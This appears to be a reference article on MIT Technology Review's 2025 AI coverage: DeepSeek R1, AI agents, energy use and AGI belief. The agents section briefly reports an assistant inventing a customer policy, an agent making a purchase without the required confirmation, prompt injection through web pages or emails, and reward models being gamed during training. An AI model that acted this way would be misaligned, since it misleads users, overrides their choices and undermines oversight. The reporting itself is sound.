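# MIT Technology Review's AI coverage in 2025: DeepSeek, agents, energy, AGI belief and the "hype correction"

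## The magazine, DeepSeek R1 and AI agents, January to July 2025

MIT Technology Review is an American technology magazine, founded in 1899 and owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It describes its coverage as independent of its owner. Its reporting on artificial intelligence grew more sceptical during 2025. In January it covered DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that frightened investors. Stories about AI "agents" and an investigation of AI's energy use followed, and in December the magazine published "Hype Correction", a package of articles arguing that people should expect less of generative AI than they had been led to expect.

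Mat Honan edits the magazine. According to his MIT Technology Review biography, he directs the print edition, website, newsletters and podcasts, and came from BuzzFeed News, where he started the technology desk. Will Douglas Heaven wrote the longer pieces on how models work and what people believe about them. James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart led the energy investigation, Caiwei Chen reported on Chinese AI, and Grace Huckins wrote the main feature on agents.

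Some of this work had outside funding. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI, lists the energy investigation, "Power Hungry", among the stories it supported, and a Tarbell fellowship placed the reporter Michelle Kim at the magazine. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among Tarbell's own funders. All three also fund work on the dangers of advanced AI. The magazine spent the autumn doubting that powerful AI was close, although a reader might expect money from these funders to favour alarming stories about it.

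Four terms recur in the coverage. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict text. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which usually makes its answers better but also longer, and uses more energy. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An AI agent is an LLM-based system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps with little human direction.

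### DeepSeek R1

Liang Wenfeng, the head of the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and four days later the magazine ran Chen's "How a top Chinese AI model overcame US sanctions". Chen reported DeepSeek's claim that R1 matched or beat o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the previous autumn, on several benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The United States had barred Chinese firms from buying the best Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek reworked its training process to suit chips that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. Liang had also stockpiled older A100 chips before the ban. Estimates of that stockpile ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 chips, which leaves DeepSeek's total resources uncertain. Chen concluded that the sanctions were pushing Chinese firms towards efficiency instead of holding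 them back.

Heaven's "How DeepSeek ripped up the AI playbook" followed on 31 January. According to its subtitle, the article would explain why everyone was going to follow the company's lead. Heaven argued that the larger news was DeepSeek's published account of how it had built R1 and an earlier model, V3, because it showed that reasoning models were much easier to make than people outside the top labs had assumed.

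Investors had already reacted by then. Rai and Purnell (2025), in *What is China's DeepSeek*, reported that Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, erasing $589 billion of value, a stock market record. Fortune (2025) put the total loss across technology stocks above $1 trillion. Investors reasoned that if a good model needed fewer and worse chips, companies would buy fewer of them. Rai and Purnell also reported the opposite view, that cheaper AI would spread faster and benefit the whole industry. Meta's shares closed higher that day. Spending on chips and data centres kept climbing through 2025 and 2026, which supported the optimists' view.

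*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper on the model, compares R1 with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. It uses OpenAI's published scores for o1 because DeepSeek had trouble accessing that model from mainland China.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
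| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The word "matched" is fair for mathematics and contest programming, but R1 was far behind on factual recall and could not use tools such as a search engine to compensate. Like other Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek's app deflected questions about the Tiananmen Square protests and Taiwan.

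### How the training works

OpenAI had shown in 2024 that a model could improve its answers by spending longer on reasoning, but had not explained how it trained one to do this. DeepSeek published its method. It started with V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. From this it first produced an experimental model, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone (trial and error with a score), without any worked examples of good reasoning.

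One round of the training goes as follows. The engineers give the model a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition problem whose solution is a number. The model writes 16 separate answers. A simple program scores each one, giving 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 if it does not, with a further reward for setting out the reasoning in the required format. Then the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with its siblings:

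advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four answers is right, and the format reward is ignored, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The training step then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the right answer more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. To keep the model from changing too much, training caps the credit a single update can get from changing an answer's probability. It also applies a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which the engineers refresh every 400 steps.

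Under this formula, a rare correct answer gets a large advantage (about +3.87 for one right answer in 16). If all the answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore only works on a base model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time. This matters for Heaven's argument because reasoning models turned out to be easy to build only for someone who already has a strong base model, which is where most of the money goes.

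Older methods train a second network, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going as the model writes it. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average score instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, the older method came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO seems to be mainly cheaper and more convenient.

Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as reasoning that emerged by itself, and describes an "aha moment" when the use of "wait" suddenly increased. Some caution seems right, because the jump in "wait" came after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer, which gave the model more room to reconsider. The paper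 also warns that the vivid first-person style of the finished R1 mostly reflects its makers' design choices. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, peer-reviewed the version that *Nature* published in September 2025. He told Science News, for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that the company "basically showed its hand", but he thought it premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models.

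R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added more stages to make R1 itself:

1. The engineers fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They had the resulting model write many answers, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of these plus 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
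4. They ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also used reward models, which are networks that predict what people would prefer.

They used those preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because in longer runs the model learned to score well without getting better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) gives a similar reason for the order of the stages, saying that a reward model's scores are safe to use only after training with rule-based checks has made the reasoning solid.

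### What the $5.6 million paid for

The $5.576 million figure that moved markets is for training V3, not R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases it on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The main training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and the finishing stages took 5,000.

The same paragraph states that the sum excludes earlier research and all experiments on designs and data before the final run. The sum also leaves out salaries and uses rental prices for the chips, although the report describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s as the company's own. V3's post-training drew on the reasoning ability of an early model in the R1 series, and the cost of developing that model is excluded too. DeepSeek did not hide any of this, but the figure became misleading when people compared the cost of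 one successful run with the entire AI budgets of American companies.

In September, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that R1 itself cost $294,000 to train, on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. In DeepSeek's table, the $294,000 is 147,000 chip-hours at the same $2 each, again for the final runs only.

Within those limits, the number is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size and design should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The reported number can therefore be explained without supposing that DeepSeek hid a much larger final run or found a way around the known relation between computation and quality. Much of the saving comes from V3's "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of the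 model's 671 billion parameters for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips for similar or worse results, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

A harder objection is that some of V3's ability may rest on work that OpenAI paid for. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages V3 was trained on contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them on purpose.

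Chen and Liang give different accounts of the sanctions. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* agrees with Chen that export controls cannot completely stop a country from building models near the frontier. But it also quotes Liang saying that money had never been the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Both accounts can be true, because a chip shortage can make engineers more efficient and still hold them back.

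### Did everyone follow DeepSeek's lead?

Other developers largely followed DeepSeek's method. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers became a standard part of building a model, in China and elsewhere. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the training costs of open models, several of which appear to draw on DeepSeek's work. MiniMax-M1, from another Chinese company, is also a mixture-of-experts model, and its reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800 chips and cost $530,000. It is less clear that the American labs were following DeepSeek, because OpenAI had already used the method for o1 but kept the details private.

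Other models did not automatically need as little computing time as V3. Training Apertus, a Swiss public model in the same list, took about 6 million GPU hours on newer chips, roughly twice V3's total, for about the same amount of text. Apertus has about a tenth as many parameters as V3 but uses all 70 billion of them for every token.

The forecast was only half right about openness. In the weeks after R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mused publicly about releasing open models, as Fortune recalled that March, and in August the company released one, gpt-oss. Baidu also opened its ERNIE 4.5 models. But at the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still keep the weights of their strongest models private, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. R1 had made it look as though that gap might close completely. It hasn't, though it is still far smaller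 than most American observers would have guessed in 2024. "A lot of us, including myself, got this wrong," the political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Fortune about China's ability to make such breakthroughs.

### Agents on trial

In January, Altman forecast that agents might join the workforce during 2025, and by spring the magazine was trying them out. The best known new agent was Manus, from the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect. Manus runs several existing language models together and gives them a web browser and other tools. Chen gave it three tasks for "Everyone in AI is talking about Manus. We put it to the test", published on 11 March.

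Chen first asked Manus for a list of reporters who cover Chinese technology. It returned five names, with uneven detail about their work, and cited a lack of time when she complained. After she pressed, it produced a thorough list of 30. She then asked it to find a two-bedroom apartment in New York with "some kind of outdoor space", which Manus took to mean only a private terrace or balcony until she clarified. The largest job was to nominate 50 people for the magazine's annual list of innovators under 35. Manus took three hours and produced only three full profiles until Chen asked again, and its final list favoured certain universities and fields. Paywalls and CAPTCHAs blocked some of the research, and the service crashed often.

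Chen was still fairly positive. Manus behaved like a capable intern who needed supervision, and it cost about $2 a task, roughly a tenth as much as OpenAI's comparable research tool. Other early users also had mixed opinions. Fortune (2025) quoted the immunologist Derya Unutmaz praising "great quality outcomes", while Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called the service "a half-finished product".

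All three of Chen's tasks improved when a person stepped in, which matters because an agent's uncorrected mistakes add up over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it finishes a 20-step job correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes correctly 82% of the time. This model is pessimistic, since real agents sometimes notice and repair their errors, but it explains why a chatbot that seems reliable can make a poor agent, and why a modest gain in reliability can make long tasks feasible. The length of the tasks that agents could finish did grow quickly over the following year.

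Yoav Shoham, a Stanford professor emeritus who co-founded the AI company AI21, complained in "Don't let hype about AI agents get ahead of reality" (July 2025) that agents were unreliable and that companies were applying the word "agent" to everything from simple scripts upwards. As an example of unreliability, he cited the coding company Cursor, whose automated support assistant told customers that they could use the software on only one device. No such policy existed, and some customers cancelled. Shoham also doubted that agents from different firms would work together soon, because a shared protocol lets them exchange messages but doesn't ensure that they mean the same thing by them. He wanted engineers to surround the language model with checks and ordinary software, which is roughly what AI21 sells. Weeks later, after OpenAI and Amazon had launched new agent products, he warned again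 in the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that "we risk mistaking basic automation for breakthrough innovation".

Huckins worried more that people would trust agents with too much than that agents would disappoint. Her feature of 12 June, "Are we ready to hand AI agents the keys?", opens with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe nearly a trillion dollars off American shares within 20 minutes. In a more recent example, a *Washington Post* columnist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, expecting suggestions, and the agent bought a carton for $31 including delivery. It did so without asking, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before any irreversible step.

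The feature also describes deliberate misuse. In research by Daniel Kang and colleagues, teams of agents had already broken into systems through flaws that nobody had described to them. Attackers can also target an agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that it will read. Huckins reported that there was no foolproof defence against such misuse, or against agents that depart from their developers' intentions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told her that continuing to build agents in the current way was "playing Russian roulette with humanity".

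The firmest proposal had come in March from Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, all then at the AI company Hugging Face. Their opinion piece, "Why handing over total control to AI agents would be a huge mistake", drew on a February research paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They place agents on a scale. At the low end, a fixed program processes the model's output or uses it to choose between set paths. Further up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue to another step. At the top, it writes and runs new code without human constraints. They argue that risk grows with each step up because people have fewer chances to catch errors, and because an agent with access to many systems can combine them, for instance by posting a private message in public. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported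 an attack by more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems.

Huckins also presents a reasonable reply from those who favour more autonomy, which is that agents are useful because people hand over control to them. If a person must approve every click, the agent saves them little work. Mitchell and her co-authors accept part of this argument, since they list real benefits, such as helping people who cannot easily use their hands, and Hugging Face itself publishes software for building agents. They object to full autonomy.

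Their argument is strongest where a mistake cannot be undone. It is weaker as a case for a general ban, because the risks of autonomy have to be weighed against its benefits, and because the boundary is hard to find in practice. By late 2026 developers routinely let agents write and run code for hours at a time, with limits on which files, accounts and networks the agents can reach. Such agents are close to the top of the scale judged by what they do on their own, but well short of it judged by what they can reach. An agent that sometimes asks permission but can use a credit card, like the one that bought the eggs, can do more damage than one that works unsupervised in a sealed test environment.

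## Measuring AI's energy use, May to September 2025

DeepSeek R1's low training cost had led investors to expect that AI would need less computing power, and so less electricity. On 31 January, in "DeepSeek might not be such good news for energy after all", O'Donnell pointed out that they had overlooked the extra energy a reasoning model uses to write longer answers to each query. Scott Chamberlin, an engineer who had built environmental measurement tools at Microsoft and Intel, tested a smaller version of R1 against a Meta model of the same size. He asked both whether it is acceptable to lie to protect someone's feelings. DeepSeek's model wrote about 1,000 words and used 17,800 joules (about 5 watt-hours, or Wh), 41% more than Meta's. Over 40 prompts, the two models were about equally efficient, but DeepSeek's used 87% more energy because its answers were much longer. The test was small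 and did not include the full R1.

O'Donnell and Crownhart spent six months on the main story of "Power Hungry", the package that the magazine published on 20 May. In another story in the package, David Rotman described a Louisiana utility's plan to build three gas plants to supply a Meta data centre, and warned that AI could keep the United States dependent on gas for decades. Blum (2026) reported in *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* that the plan had grown to more than three times as many plants. Crownhart doubted that new nuclear reactors would arrive soon enough to help much. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a wave of nuclear deals backed by large cloud companies, several of which are also backing fusion as a hedge. Fusion could begin to contribute by the mid-2030s.

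Heaven gave reasons for optimism, including more efficient models, chips and cooling. In an opinion piece, Costa Samaras, Emma Strubell and Ramayya Krishnan argued that AI's energy use was still small, but that how companies and governments handled its growth mattered a great deal.

### How the reporters did the math

The main story was "We did the math on AI's energy footprint. Here's the story you haven't heard." O'Donnell and Crownhart wanted to know how much energy one request to a chatbot uses. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would not give them useful numbers, so they substituted open-weight models, whose electricity use outsiders can measure.

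For text, the reporters chose Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Researchers at the University of Michigan, who run a benchmark called ML.ENERGY, measured the energy that Nvidia H100 chips (GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing) used to answer various prompts, such as a request for a travel itinerary for Istanbul. A data centre also has to power ordinary processors, memory, fans and cooling, so the reporters doubled the GPU figure, using the rule of thumb that GPUs account for about half of the total. The smallest Llama model used 57 joules of GPU energy per answer, for an estimated total of 114 joules. The largest used 3,353 joules, for an estimated total of 6,706.

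They measured image generation the same way, using Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. This kind of model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, so its energy use depends mainly on the number of steps and the size of the image. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, who wrote the magazine's March piece on agents with three others, measured two versions of a video model, CogVideoX.

| Output | Model | Joules | Wh |
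|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 114 | 0.03 |
| Text answer | Llama 3.1 405B | 6,706 | 1.9 |
| Standard image | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2,282 | 0.6 |
| Image with twice as many steps | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 4,402 | 1.2 |
| Short video, 8 frames a second | CogVideoX, August 2024 version | 109,000 | 30 |
| Five-second video, 16 frames a second | CogVideoX, version of three months later | 3.4 million | 944 |

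The number after each Llama model's name is its parameter count in billions. The larger model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smaller one and used about 59 times as much energy, roughly as expected for models that use all their parameters for every token.

The reporters converted electricity use to emissions at 402.49 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, an answer from the largest Llama model produces about 0.75 grams, and the newer video about 380 grams. They also reported research finding that data centres' electricity is 48% more carbon-intensive than the American average. If so, using an average for the whole grid understates data centres' emissions by about a third.

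### The charity runner's 2.9 kilowatt-hours

O'Donnell and Crownhart illustrated their results with an imaginary charity runner. The runner asks an AI model 15 questions about fundraising, then makes 10 attempts at a flyer image and three at a five-second Instagram video. Together, these requests would use about 2.9 kWh, enough to run a microwave for over three and a half hours.

Their own figures give the breakdown:

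- 15 answers × 6,706 joules = 28 Wh
- 10 images × 4,402 joules = 12 Wh
- 3 videos × 3.4 million joules = 2,833 Wh

Video therefore makes up between 98% and 99% of the total, while the questions and images together would run a microwave for about three minutes. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, the writer Andy Masley accepted the measurements and called most of the article great. His main criticism was that the example was "drastically misleading", because readers would think their chatbot questions were responsible for most of the energy use.

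He was right about this. The reporters could have fixed the problem with one more sentence, and they must have seen the breakdown when they added up the total. The example also depends on which version of the video model the runner picks. With the August version, the whole day's use falls from 2.9 kWh to about 0.13 kWh. Further on, O'Donnell and Crownhart wrote that average individual users are not responsible for most of AI's power demand, but the microwave comparison spread more widely than that qualification. TechRadar's *You'll be as annoyed as me when you learn how much energy* led with the hour of microwaving per video and credited the calculations to "MIT".

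Masley also objected to the reporters' claim that without more disclosure from the companies "we have little to go on at all". He assumed that Microsoft and OpenAI owned 800,000 H100s, ran them all day at their full 700 watts and used them only to answer a billion ChatGPT messages a day. That gives 13.4 Wh a message, which he offered as a ceiling. The figure leaves out cooling and the rest of the server, so it isn't quite a ceiling (doubling it to include them, as the magazine did with its own estimates, would give 27 Wh), but it shows that outsiders could rule out the more extreme guesses.

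In February, the research institute Epoch AI had already published a better estimate. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* put a typical query to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, at about 0.3 Wh. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 500 tokens per answer. At two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, an answer takes 10¹⁴ operations. An H100 chip can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but probably does about a tenth of that when serving users, so an answer takes about one second of chip time. Including its share of the server and building, the chip draws up to 1,500 watts, and perhaps 70% of that on average, so an answer uses about 1,050 joules, or 0.3 Wh. Long inputs use much more energy, around 2.5 Wh for a document of 10,000 tokens and almost 40 Wh for one of 100,000.

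O'Donnell and Crownhart cited this estimate and noted that it fell between their smallest and largest Llama results. They added that the experts they consulted thought the real number was, if anything, higher. Masley thought GPT-4o more likely used less energy than the largest Llama model, because it was probably a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek's V3.

### From one answer to the national grid

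American data centres used about 200 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, roughly as much as Thailand, according to Energy Central's summary of *We did the math on AI's energy footprint* (O'Donnell and Crownhart, 2025). The article reported that data centres' share of US electricity might rise from 4.4% to 12% by 2028. AI alone could then use as much electricity each year as 22% of US households.

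Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who made these forecasts, expected AI to use between 165 and 326 TWh in 2028. Only the upper figure corresponds to the electricity use of 22% of US households. The household comparison can mislead because homes use well under half of the country's electricity, and even the upper figure would be around 7% of the national total. Generating that much electricity would release about 130 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at the magazine's emissions rate, which the reporters compared to driving more than 300 billion miles.

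The companies' own plans also implied rising demand for power. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, and Anthropic had suggested that the country build another 50 gigawatts of dedicated power by 2027. Running non-stop, 50 gigawatts of capacity would supply 438 TWh a year, more than the laboratory's upper figure for AI. But companies that want power have reason to ask for a lot of it, and announced projects are often scaled back or delayed. In December, the magazine examined whether the spending made financial sense.

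The small amount of energy used per message is hard to reconcile with AI's large total. By the article's calculation, a billion ChatGPT messages a day at 0.3 Wh each use 109 gigawatt-hours a year, enough for about 10,400 American homes. That is less than a thousandth of what US data centres used in 2024. Masley calculated from the article's other figures that ChatGPT accounted for at most about 1% of AI's electricity use.

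Some of the rest went to training new models, generating images and video, and running business software, and much "AI" has nothing to do with chatbots. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) complained on the day of publication that the article did not distinguish between these uses. It described AI as the reason data centres doubled their electricity use between 2017 and 2023, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so most of that growth came before the generative AI boom. Willison still agreed that most individual prompts use very little energy and that the total is substantial.

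### The companies publish some numbers

On 10 June, three weeks after the package, Altman wrote in a blog post quoted by Willison that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not explain what counted as an average query or which equipment the figure covered. In July the French company Mistral, working with the country's environmental agency, published a fuller assessment of its Large 2 model. According to the assessment, a 400-token answer emits 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and uses 45 millilitres of water.

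Google disclosed the most. It announced its results on 21 August in *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), under the tagline "We did the math", the same words as the magazine's headline. The accompanying paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, measured on the machines that serve real users. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, spare machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02, and cooling and other building overheads another 0.02.

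The data from Elsworth and colleagues can be used to check the magazine's doubling, which they mention directly. In their data, total energy is 1.72 times that of the AI chips, which would lower the largest Llama model's figure from 6,706 joules to about 5,770. The difference is small, and Google's data centres waste unusually little energy, so doubling may be more accurate for other companies.

They also found a bigger source of error. Two benchmarks differed about sixfold on the energy needed to run the same model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One result implied about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour (1.7 Wh each) and the other about 3,600 (0.28 Wh). The likely reason is batching, in which a chip handles many people's requests at once and uses less energy on each. Some benchmarks send only one request at a time. ML.ENERGY, the benchmark behind the magazine's text figures, is designed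 to imitate a busy commercial service, so the reporters had picked the more realistic kind of test.

Google's low figure of 0.24 Wh is for the median text prompt and excludes training. To find it, Elsworth and colleagues averaged the energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models, and took the one that served the middle prompt. They chose a median because a few very demanding prompts would pull up an average. Those prompts still use electricity, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would not give Google's total. The reported emissions figure of 0.03 grams per prompt includes credit for the clean power Google buys. Without that credit, the electricity alone comes to about 0.08 grams, using the emissions rate the paper gives for the grids Google draws on.

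O'Donnell discussed the omissions in a September article, "Three big things we still don't know about AI's energy burden". The new figures covered text chats, and the public could learn little from them about other uses of AI or how much electricity the whole industry would need.

The magazine made a stronger claim in its prize entry for "Power Hungry", which became a finalist for technology reporting by a medium-sized newsroom. According to the entry, Online Journalism Awards' *Power Hungry*, OpenAI and Google had "validated" the project's conclusions by releasing figures in line with its estimates. This is partly true for text. Both companies' figures fall within the magazine's range of 0.03 to 1.9 Wh, but almost any plausible figure would. The article had also warned that its results could not serve as a proxy for ChatGPT. Google's data did support the method, particularly the allowance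 for overheads. But neither company had released a figure for images or video, and video accounted for nearly all of the runner's 2.9 kWh.

### Was the video figure too high?

Luccioni returned to the subject in September 2025 with *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025). The team ran seven open models on an H100, with 50 prompts each, and counted the energy used by the GPU, processor and memory.

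| Model | Frame size (pixels) | Frames | Wh per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 512 × 512 | 16 | 0.14 |
| LTX-Video | 512 × 704 | 121 | 3.7 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 480 × 720 | 49 | 25 |
| WAN2.1-1.3B | 720 × 1280 | 81 | 90 |
| WAN2.1-14B | 720 × 1280 | 81 | 415 |

Most of the difference between the 25 Wh figure for CogVideoX-5B and the magazine's 944 Wh comes from comparing two versions of the model. CogVideoX-5B makes small videos at eight frames a second, like the August version that Luccioni had measured for the magazine at 30 Wh, which is fairly close to 25. The 944 Wh figure is for the later version, whose description fits CogVideoX 1.5, which makes 81 frames of 1,360 by 768 pixels.

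A video's energy use grows faster than its size because the model cuts the clip into small patches and, at every step, compares each patch with all the others. Doubling the number of patches quadruples the comparisons. Delavande and colleagues confirmed on the smaller WAN2.1 model that energy grows roughly with the square of the frame size and of the number of frames, but only in proportion to the number of steps. CogVideoX 1.5 generates three times as many pixels per frame as CogVideoX-5B and 1.65 times as many frames, or about five times as many pixels in total. It should therefore use about 25 times as much energy, and 25 times 25 Wh is about 630 Wh.

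That accounts for around two thirds of the magazine's figure, and the estimate is generous because some of the work grows less steeply. The comparison with WAN2.1-14B is harder to explain, because that model has nearly three times as many parameters as CogVideoX and makes almost as much video, yet it used less than half as much energy. The earlier test may have used inefficient software settings or measured more equipment. Either way, 944 Wh is better read as one result for one model than as the energy an AI video typically uses.

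LTX-Video produced Delavande and colleagues' lowest-energy five-second clip, using 3.7 Wh, less than a two-hundredth of the magazine's figure, although the team did not compare video quality. If the charity runner had used LTX-Video, the whole day would have taken about 51 Wh. With WAN2.1-14B it would have taken 1.3 kWh, still nearly all of it for video. Commercial services may use less energy than either model, since the team left out known ways of saving energy, such as reusing parts of the calculation from one step to the next.

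### Longer answers and coding agents in 2026

Later estimates have mostly confirmed the low figures for ordinary chat. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that a 2026 Microsoft Research study in the journal *Joule* estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query. Epoch AI's 2026 overview gives about 0.6 Wh for a reply from a free chatbot, but this includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. According to the consultancy Brainpool AI, Google was still the only company by mid-2026 to have published a detailed figure per prompt, and Anthropic had published none.

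O'Donnell's January point about reasoning models has held up well. In the Microsoft study, long reasoning answers used about 3.9 Wh, some 13 times the median and twice the magazine's highest result for text. Agents use even more energy because they call a model repeatedly while they work. In January 2026 Willison shared an estimate by Simon P. Couch, a heavy user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, that Couch's daily use took as much energy as about 4,400 typical queries. That is roughly the electricity a dishwasher uses in one run, and more than the magazine's figure for generating a five-second video.

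## The October essay comparing belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory

Technology companies justify much of their spending on data centres by what they expect AI to become. They hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass people at nearly all of them. Heaven (2025) argued in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* that this hope had taken over an industry for reasons that have little to do with evidence. The essay was published on 30 October 2025 in a series called "The New Conspiracy Age".

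Parts of the American press had been taking the prospect of AGI more seriously. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2025) described how the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein had said in March that "person after person" from AI labs and government was telling him AGI was about to happen. His colleague Kevin Roose warned soon afterwards that almost everyone was underestimating it. Heaven had covered AI for more than a decade and remembered when hardly anyone in the field used the term "AGI".

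### Three marks of a conspiracy theory

Heaven's comparison rests on three features of conspiracy theories, which Guillaud (2025), in *Intelligence artificielle générale*, set out for French readers.

- **A flexible scheme.** Believers can keep believing when events don't go to plan. AGI has no precise definition and its expected date keeps moving, so a missed deadline never counts as a failure.
- **A hidden truth.** The better future arrives only if believers uncover what others cannot see. Heaven found that people in Silicon Valley discuss AGI in mystical terms. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, reportedly led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings.
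- **A hope of salvation.** Enthusiasts expect AGI to cure disease and bring abundance. Others expect it to kill everyone, which Heaven treats as a darker version of the same story. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told him that people are used to hearing that a new age has begun, first of computers, then of the internet and now of AI.

He also traces how a small circle of people who knew each other brought a fringe idea into the richest companies in the world. In the late 1990s Ben Goertzel ran Webmind, a New York company that was trying to build a general AI. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, later suggested "artificial general intelligence" as the title of a book Goertzel was editing. (The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but it didn't catch on.) Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who by then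 was warning that such a machine could destroy humanity, introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who became an early backer. OpenAI followed in 2015. Altman wrote in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else.

Heaven concedes that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy and that the field's results, including those of believers in AGI, are real and often astonishing. Other outlets gave these qualifications less weight. Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) reprinted part of the essay under a headline calling that fear "just another conspiracy theory", though MIT Technology Review's own headline had already left out the "not exactly". Mind Matters' *At tech mag*, from a centre that argues for human exceptionalism, welcomed the essay as a corrective to the rest of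 the media.

The sharpest disagreement in the piece comes from David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, who told Heaven that the real article of faith is the belief that AGI cannot happen. There is a serious argument for his side. Human brains are physical systems with general intelligence, so anyone who thinks no machine could ever have it should explain what stands in the way. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, making this point in 1956, when he called human beings "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". They treat the remark as an early attempt to inspire awe, but it is also the main reason to think AGI possible, though it doesn't indicate when AGI might arrive.

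### What the analogy can show

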